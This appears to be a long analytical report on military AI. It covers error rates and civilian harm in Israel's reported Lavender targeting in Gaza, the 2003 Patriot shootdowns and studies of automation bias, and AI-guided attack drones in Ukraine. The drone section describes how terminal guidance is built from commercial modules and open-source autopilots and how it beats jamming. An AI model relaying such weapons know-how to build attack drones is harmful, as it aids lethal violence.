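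Software that correctly classifies 99% of civilians can still be wrong about a large share of the people it flags, because civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose, hypothetically, that a population of 1.1 million adults includes 30,000 fighters, and a system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 27,000 fighters and wrongly flag 10,700 of the other 1,070,000 adults. About 28% of the 37,700 people flagged would not be fighters.

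Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it is why "10% error" needs a definition. The officers' figure is the share of marked people who turned out to be wrongly marked, so it corresponds to the 28% in the example, not the 1%. To bring the 28% down to 10% while still flagging 27,000 fighters, the invented system could flag only 3,000 non-fighters, or fewer than three in every thousand.

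Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The figures below are also invented.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 (60%) | 12,000 | 1,070 (0.1%) | 6% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 3,000 | 10,700 (1%) | 28% |
| Low | 29,100 (97%) | 900 | 53,500 (5%) | 65% |

The error rate among the people added by a lower threshold is much higher than the average for the whole list. Going from the middle row to the bottom one adds 2,100 fighters and 42,800 other people, so 95% of the new names are wrong. An accuracy check made at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the people added after someone lowers it. If B. is right that officers lowered it when they ran out of targets, the 90% result from the first weeks did not cover those extra names.

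A random sample of 400 would be large enough to measure the 90% accuracy rate to within about three percentage points, but the staff were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and clerks. If they counted civil defence workers as correct results, they would have understated the share of people who were not lawful targets.

Checking that each target was a man would have caught some mistakes. If half of the 10,700 people wrongly flagged in the middle row were women, rejecting them would cut the share of wrong flags from 28% to about 17%, but the other 5,350, all men, would still be flagged.

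### Harm to the people scored

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones. A Hamas member might give his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the new owner then came under suspicion. The software also marked relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. Even when it identified a militant correctly, a strike could kill the wrong people if the tracking failed. In *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), an account of *NAZA*, a soldier recalls a strike aimed at a man who had gone out and left his phone behind. The strike killed his two young daughters, who were at home.

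Such errors compound. If, again using invented figures, a system is right about a man's membership 90% of the time, about which phone is his 95% of the time, and about whether he is at home 95% of the time, it gets all three right in only 81% of cases.

Bias can enter through the training data. A source who worked with the data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on these employees' data learns to treat a civil servant's pattern of calls as suspicious, and will then find the same pattern in other civilians. War makes this worse because people who flee bombing change address, lose phones and borrow relatives' handsets, so features that may have been informative in peacetime become common across the population.

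The scoring also harms people who never become targets, because ranking a population requires collecting data on all of it. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review from an American public radio station, describes a soldier who hacked a 12-year-old girl's phone to learn whether her father was home. The data can also leak. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that in May 2024 the organisation found operational data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The data included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel, as an occupying power, must respect Palestinians' right to privacy.

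People in Gaza cannot contest the scores Lavender gives them. A man it has marked doesn't know it, and an army could hardly tell him without also warning real fighters. He can't ask for his file and point out that it belongs to someone else with the same name, as a bank customer who is refused a loan can. Any protection he has must come from the people who check his file.

### Software and the rules on civilian deaths

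Lavender's errors explain only part of the killing the officers described. Two of them said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks, and authorised more than 100 for a few senior commanders. Three said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save expensive munitions. People made these choices, and the strikes would have killed families even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct.

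An invented example shows how the two causes differ. Suppose an air force bombs 100 homes, ten of the targeted men are not fighters, and each strike also kills five civilian bystanders. That makes 510 civilian deaths. Software that identified every target correctly would prevent ten strikes and save 60 people. A rule that cut bystander deaths to one per strike would save 400, even if the software made as many errors as before.

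The permissive rules also seem to predate the reported approval of Lavender's lists by about two weeks. A separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews, traced them to an order issued at 1pm on 7 October 2023, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*. The order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives to attack low-ranking fighters. The military acknowledges using numerical thresholds but says they only determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

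Still, the software and the rules each increased the other's effect. In earlier wars, the only people the army attacked in their homes were senior commanders, a few dozen people whom analysts could investigate one by one. Without automation, the army would have run out of identified junior fighters to attack under a permissive rule. *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Gaza's health ministry had counted over 73,000 Palestinian dead, and that Israeli military officials estimated that two or three civilians died for every fighter. No published figure shows how many of the dead were killed in strikes that began with a Lavender score.

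### What the duty to verify demands

International humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that they are true. He argues that the duty covers every stage, from deciding which groups are lawful targets, through choosing the features and threshold, to finding the right person. If the duty ended once a man had been classified, an army could lawfully bomb his neighbour after carelessly mistaking one for the other. On this view, setting the threshold is itself a legal decision, and the army's first precaution is to measure how often its method is wrong.

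"Feasible" leaves room for military considerations, and Wolf reads it as weighing the civilian lives a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or fighters who escape. Halving the errors is worth much more when 20% of flags are wrong than when 1% are. He gives no maximum error rate, but thinks an extremely high one could make the attacks indiscriminate if the human operator didn't correct the errors.

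Features such as frequent changes of phone are evidence of membership and do not by themselves make anyone a lawful target. Relying on such evidence is not objectionable in itself, since soldiers have always used uniforms to identify the enemy. But a uniform is strong evidence, whereas each of Lavender's reported features is weak, and combining weak features is only as reliable as the data used.

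One officer defended the short checks by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". This argument is persuasive when a soldier is under fire, but much less so when a man's name sat in a tracking program until he came home to sleep, because analysts could have used the wait to check who owned the phone. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and argues that a force that chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. If the officers' account is accurate, a 20-second check for a male voice, with a known error rate of one in ten, looks very hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the practice violated the law systematically and gravely. The military says that analysts did the verification the law requires and that the database merely helped them.

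### Proposed safeguards and the military objections

An army could improve accuracy the most by requiring corroborating evidence that played no part in the score, such as a human source or an observed military act. In the middle row of the table, suppose a second check confirms 90% of the fighters and mistakenly confirms 5% of the others. That would leave 24,300 fighters and 535 other people, reducing the share of wrong flags from 28% to about 2%. The second check must be independent of the first, because relying on evidence from the same borrowed phone would make both wrong.

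The military disadvantage in this example is that 2,700 fighters drop off the list, and some of them may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. Corroboration and a minimum review period also take time. Reviewing 37,000 files for half an hour each would take 50 analysts, working eight-hour days, more than six weeks. An army could shorten the review by attacking fewer junior fighters, but the officers said their commanders were shouting for more targets. A longer review would also not necessarily be a better one, because of automation bias.

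B.'s objection was that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Wolf agrees that software need not make more mistakes than people, so a ban could in principle increase civilian deaths. Settling this would require a comparison of the two methods on the same cases, which nobody has published.

Human Rights Watch also wants armies to exclude data that are unreliable or were collected in breach of human rights. This would protect privacy and remove some poor evidence, such as address changes during a mass displacement. Intelligence services would object that they need secret collection to find people who hide among civilians, and that with less data, analysts may find it harder to tell apart two men with the same name. A narrower limit seems easier to defend, under which a force could keep the data to check a specific suspicion but not use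 them to score everyone.

Human Rights Watch's most far-reaching proposal is an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put such safeguards in place. The IDF says its tools already serve only as aids and its procedures forbid relying on them as the sole basis for a target. A treaty that copied the IDF's wording would change nothing in Israel's written rules, and if the officers are right, they relied solely on the tools despite those rules.

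Limits on the number of civilian deaths seem to have had more effect. B. recalled that when the limit fell from 15 to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because families were at home. The army then raised the limit again.

Records could show whether officers followed the rules. For each strike, the system could store the score, the threshold that day, the evidence the analyst opened and how long the file stayed open. Armies have good reason to keep such logs secret, since fighters who learned which features affect the score would change their habits, but a military prosecutor or a cleared investigator could still read them. The military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war, and with these logs a reviewer could see whether the analyst had looked at anything besides the score.

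## Patriot missile shootdowns and experiments on trust in machines

Critics of Maven and Lavender suspect that people in a hurry accept a machine's output too readily, a suspicion older than machine learning. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets and killed the three men aboard. Researchers have since tested how often people defer to machines in similar tasks, with mixed results.

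### The Tornado and the Hornet

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the object an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

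The computer had worked as programmed. It classified an object as an anti-radiation missile partly by its flight path and partly by its failure to answer the IFF challenge. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

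Several other protections had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The published route for returning aircraft did not account for the Patriots' positions. The inquiry also blamed doctrine and training that taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

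On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The system had again mistaken an aircraft for a missile. The British summary covers only the Tornado, so it is less clear what the second crew saw and how long they had. By the time of this second shootdown, according to Breaking Defense, the Army had introduced new safety measures meant to put humans firmly in control.

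Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, compared with nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter. This is the base-rate problem again. If the system mistook just one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would be wrong. In those conditions, it was dangerous to follow the rule "trust the system", even if the system seldom made mistakes.

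Experts disagree about the underlying cause. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, argued in *Patriot Wars* (Center for a New American Security, 2017) that an automated system becomes fully automated in practice if its crew is poorly trained. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but added that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

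Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead emphasises the distance between the soldiers who use military software and the contractors who write it. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot computer lost precision after running for too long. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for that long without restarting it. The Tornado inquiry partly supports both explanations, since it criticised the training as well as the programmed criteria.

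### Written rules and learned ones

In 2003, Patriot classified targets using written rules, so investigators could find the fault fairly easily by comparing those rules with the Tornado's descent. A machine-learning model has no such rules to check. Investigators can test how it responds to similar flight paths, but they may not be able to explain its responses, and retraining it to fix one error can introduce others.

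The lessons about the crew apply more directly to learned systems. The crew had a label on a screen, a minute to decide and no independent source to check the label against, and a better classifier would not have changed any of that. The missing IFF reply is also relevant, because learned systems can likewise treat missing data as a sign of hostility.

Greater accuracy may weaken human checks, because someone who has seen a system be right 999 times in a row has little reason to look hard at the thousandth case. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

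### An aircraft identification test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a decision much like the Patriot crew's. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft and some features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

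The researchers expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's knowledge increased, in line with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The results roughly fit this pattern. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
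|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These differences are modest, and very few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. The study also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that teaching people about AI would move them along the curve. Skill at the task mattered as well. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

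Rates of 20% or 25% understate how often people deferred to the adviser when it disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the adviser was right half the time, so it should have disagreed with about half of the first answers. People have little reason to change an answer that the adviser has just confirmed, so a rate of 25% implies that they switched in roughly half of the disagreements. Not all of these switches were automation bias, because the adviser was sometimes right.

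### Experiments with soldiers and students

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

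The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored much higher than the civilians on every measure of AI background. They also got 77% of practice answers right, against the civilians' 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But the civilians came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier, and the researchers accept that they cannot prove training caused the gap. The cadets also had not spent years with a system that was nearly always right, as an experienced Patriot crew might have.

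People seem more likely to defer to a machine when they are less sure of what they have seen. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone task with 135 students. The students saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared with one of the images. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Those who changed their answers had been less confident from the start.

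By contrast, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian Army, found that software that labelled objects on a screen had no significant effect on choices to shoot in simple battlefield scenes. Participants trusted their own eyes in these scenes, and the software only labelled objects and did not argue with them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was closer to the position of Holbrook's students, because it could see the aircraft only through the system that had misclassified it.

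Advice can also change moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After written advice to minimise total deaths, 48.8% of those with a robot and 47.6% of those with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked them twice. This casts less doubt on the finding that robot and human advisers had similar effects, although the groups were small.

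Shorter deadlines seem to make a machine's errors harder to catch. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with unmanned vehicles in which people detected fewer of an AI's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Other tasks differ from the one in the experiment, but the result is a reason for concern wherever a person must quickly catch a machine's error, including in the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza and in human control of nuclear use.

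### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite error and reject a machine's correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. *Machine Failing* uses the same disaster as an example of poor software development, so it is not a clear case of misplaced distrust.

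In the West Point experiment, rejecting correct advice looks far more common than automation bias. The published rates are 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but these are probably much too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer, and their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as having rejected its advice. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds in total. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, which suggests that it includes all those with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the participant.

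Officers do express distrust of AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the survey measured attitudes, and officers who say they distrust AI may still accept its advice when they have only a minute to decide.

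### Skill, guilt and blame

An operator who spends all day approving correct labels gets little practice at finding wrong ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also discuss "moral deskilling", in which people lose practice at making ethical judgements. *Tools of war and virtue* argues that this is a problem for institutions more than individuals, since a drone operator may not see enough of a campaign to notice that its growing scale has changed what is morally at stake. The concern is reasonable but so far rests mostly on argument, and testing it would require following operators for years.

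Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates a person's moral beliefs. Software could affect it by making a decision feel less like the operator's own, or by leaving the operator feeling guilty about a death he had little chance of preventing.

Salatino and colleagues found some evidence for the first effect. Their 36 Belgian cadets and officers played drone operators and rated their responsibility for each decision from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 without AI support and 69.1 with it. Ratings were also slightly lower when participants had four seconds to decide instead of 15. The drop with AI is small, and the study did not report that AI changed how often people attacked. The same group's earlier paper, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), did find that an aggressive or a cautious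 AI influenced cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases. Neither experiment can measure moral injury, because nobody died in them, whereas the Patriot crew had to live with having killed two allies.

The Patriot crew were the obvious people to blame because they had fired, but they hadn't written the classification criteria, planned the air routes or sent the battery to war without its communications equipment.

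### The accountability gap

Some philosophers argue that such cases leave an accountability gap, where a machine could cause a wrongful death and nobody would properly be to blame. In their view, blaming the machine makes no sense, and a person deserves blame for a death only if he could have foreseen it and acted differently. A programmer can't foresee everything a learning system will do, a commander may not understand how it works, and an operator with only a few seconds can't check it.

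The usual legal reply is that existing law already assigns responsibility to people and states. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever equipment they use. Commanders must prevent and punish violations by their subordinates, and they can be criminally liable for violations they should have known about. A court can also judge a commander's decision to field a system without asking about its error rate.

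This reply is convincing for states but less so for individuals. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a long series of small mistakes may involve neither. The Tornado inquiry named eight contributory factors, which involved many different people. Blame is spread this way in disasters without AI too, so machine learning did not create the problem. Machine learning makes the problem worse if errors become harder to foresee. Thorough testing reduces the problem, because a commander who has seen the test results can't claim to have been surprised.

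The public may still want someone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people blamed a team of humans and robots about as much as an all-human team. They also attributed moral responsibility to AI systems. This supports the fear that people will demand punishment even when nobody deserves it, and that punishment could easily fall on a junior operator.

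### Which measures have evidence behind them

Some of the most practical remedies proposed after the Tornado's loss concerned the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. A working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, however much the Patriot crew trusted their screen.

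The best evidence for training is the West Point comparison, which is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that short courses may backfire, since a little familiarity with AI was associated with more reliance on it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can themselves build in bias. A sensible course would therefore include many false alarms from the particular system its students will use. The Tornado battery's training lacked these, and none of the experiments tested a course that included them.

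The evidence partly supports displays of uncertainty. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. In the full nine-country sample, it mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI. In both experiments, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the results show that some people respond to information about reliability, but not whether it improves their decisions.

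Designers can also make users weigh the evidence themselves before accepting advice, which is called cognitive forcing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists cognitive forcing and displays of certainty as the two main approaches to over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted users to question and independently verify the output, so cognitive forcing probably has the best experimental support. However, asking users for an answer first is not enough. Holbrook's students gave their answers before the robot spoke and still gave way in most disagreements, because they had no new evidence to support their answers. The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado would have needed a working data link to get such evidence.

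Giving people authority to refuse has a similar weakness. Holbrook's robot told the students that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. The Patriot crew could also have held fire, but they believed a missile was about to hit them. None of the experiments varied how much authority people had or the consequences of refusing, so they do not show whether a stronger right to refuse would help.

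A documented chain of responsibility has no experimental support either, though its main purpose is to make people answerable afterwards. For a Patriot battery, it would record who set the classification criteria, who approved the rules of engagement and who accepted the deployment without communications equipment. Those people would then know in advance what they had to answer for. The record has to cover these earlier decisions because anyone relying on a log of only the order to fire would always trace responsibility to the crew.

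## AI-guided drones in Ukraine and their spread to armed groups

Pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine often lose control in the last seconds before impact because the enemy jams the radio link. Both sides have responded by adding cheap chips and software that let a drone complete the attack without its pilot. Most of the parts are ordinary commercial products, so other armies can build similar weapons, and in principle so can militias and drug cartels.

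### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that hobbyists originally raced. A pilot watches the picture from the drone's camera and steers by radio, and a jammer drowns out the radio signals. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. The pilot tends to lose control on the final approach, when steering matters most.

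Onboard image recognition removes the need for a radio link at that stage. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target such as a truck in the video and flips a switch. The software marks the truck with a box and looks for it in each new camera frame, while a second program steers the drone towards it and corrects for wind and the truck's movement. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres, the drone is already steering itself when it enters the jammed zone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration near Kyiv in which a pilot locked a drone onto a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car unaided.

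The pilot still decides where to fly, what to attack and when to lock on, so a drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense. But after locking on, the pilot may be unable to reverse the decision. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to reach a target 500 metres away. If a bus pulls up beside the target in that time, some models let the pilot make small corrections while the link still works, but if jamming has cut the link, the attack goes ahead. Locking on from two kilometres away makes the drone harder to jam but lengthens this time to 72 seconds.

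### Hit rates and production

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. The CSIS study puts the rate for drones with AI guidance at 70 to 80%, which means one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These estimates come from soldiers and from companies that sell the guidance, and they are not quite consistent, because the study also reports a three- to fourfold improvement in success, but a rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold. A guided drone will probably reach a tank but may miss its vulnerable parts, so a hit may do limited damage.

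In 2024, a Ukrainian official had already predicted a rate of around 80%, as Hunder's *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones* reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the later estimate is based on measurement rather than expectation. A government test in September 2026 provides somewhat better evidence. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes how seven manufacturers had up to three attempts each to hit a moving armoured vehicle, with the pilot's hands off the controls at the end of each attempt. Six hit it at least twice and passed. A product with a true hit rate of 75% would pass this test 84% of the time, so six passes out of seven are consistent with the CSIS estimate. However, a product with a hit rate of only 50% would pass half the time, and the published scenario does not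 mention jamming.

Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million FPV drones. That year it began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, or 0.5% of the total. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, which would have meant about a million. It is unclear whether Ukraine came close. According to Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, Ukraine plans to produce 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, though this is not an official figure (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026).

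The ministry reported that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, but did not give the number for either month. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports over 257,000 verified drone strikes of all kinds in October, nearly 2.5 times as many as in January. Together, these figures imply that the AI-guided share of strikes at least roughly quadrupled, though it may have started very low.

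Figures for Russia are scarcer and come mostly from Ukraine. Before 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia was trying to supply its troops with up to 500,000 FPV drones a month, according to *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%*. In autumn 2026, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia could make 3,000 jet-powered long-range drones a month, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*. Neither figure shows how many drones have AI.

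### What each hit costs

For an army, the cost of a hit matters more than the price of a drone. Suppose an ordinary FPV drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance adds $100 to the price and raises the hit rate to 75%, the cost per hit falls to $800. The drone prices are only illustrative, but the $100 is realistic, since CSIS puts the price of one Ukrainian guidance module at $50 to $100.

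| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit | Drones for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, typical pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,333 | 667 |
| Ordinary, skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 | 250 |
| AI-guided, cheap module | $600 | 75% | $800 | 133 |
| AI-guided, disappointing results | $600 | 40% | $1,500 | 250 |
| AI-guided, expensive kit | $2,000 | 75% | $2,667 | 133 |

For a typical pilot, the $100 module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate above 18%. The gain is much smaller for a skilled pilot, and an expensive kit would make each of that pilot's hits more expensive. The last row assumes a $1,500 kit because the Pentagon agreed to pay about $50 million for 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukraine, according to *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025).

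Battlefield results are compatible with costs of this size. In autumn 2026, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military, hit 188,145 targets in 435,700 strike missions, or 43 for every 100 missions. Their commander put the average cost of killing or wounding a Russian soldier at $1,050, falling to $859 in November. All these figures cover both AI-guided and ordinary drones, and the commander's are costs per casualty, not per hit.

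### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also co-designed the nine-country aircraft identification experiment, calls the result "precise mass" in CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. Armies used to choose between a few sophisticated weapons that hit their targets and many crude ones that mostly missed. Cheap sensors, commercial computers and AI weaken that trade-off, so an army can have both accuracy and large numbers. In the table, 100 hits cost $80,000 with the cheap module and $333,000 with the typical pilot's ordinary drones.

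Horowitz and Schwartz point out in War on the Rocks that weak actors benefit too. Yemen's Houthi movement uses Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, and versions it makes itself, against ships in the Red Sea. These attacks have cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

The Houthi example also shows that precise mass does not depend entirely on AI. A Shahed can reach a fixed target by flying to coordinates entered before launch. Onboard AI helps most when the target moves or when jamming blocks satellite navigation and the pilot's signal. Having precise drones does not enable every group to field them in large numbers. Ukraine makes millions of drones because it has factories, foreign money and a mobilised population, which a militia of a few hundred people lacks.

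### Drones that choose their own targets

To choose a target without a pilot, a drone's software has to recognise categories such as trucks, fuel tanks or people, whereas following a truck that a pilot has marked only requires it to track one object. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that could choose its own target killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and find a target there, most likely a propane tank, but it crashed into a wall and exploded.

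Ukrainian investigators drew these conclusions from the wreckage of this drone and others like it in the city. The drones had no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. An unencrypted computer module contained terrain images and code that revealed what the software had been trained to attack. Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

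This was an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, because the software made the final selection of the target. But that selection does not seem to have caused the deaths. Human operators had sent the drone to a civilian site, and it failed to get around a building. If it had navigated better, it would have hit a propane tank at a petrol station, which would have been little safer for the people nearby.

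Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 without human oversight. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find its target and decide how to strike without any help, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Russia is using its target recognition against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites the military analyst Rob Lee, who told the BBC that it still makes a significant number of errors.

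### How the technology spreads

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells to students, start-ups and robot builders for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. Both armies use this civilian part, as the same kind of module processes images in the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that the German company Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine.

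Software is even easier to repurpose. The Ukrainian company ZIR System trained its recognition model on open-source data and uses ArduPilot, an autopilot that anyone can download. The American manufacturer Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later adapted it for military reconnaissance. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law made the drone in the demonstration near Kyiv, used to sell cameras for watching pets. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones.

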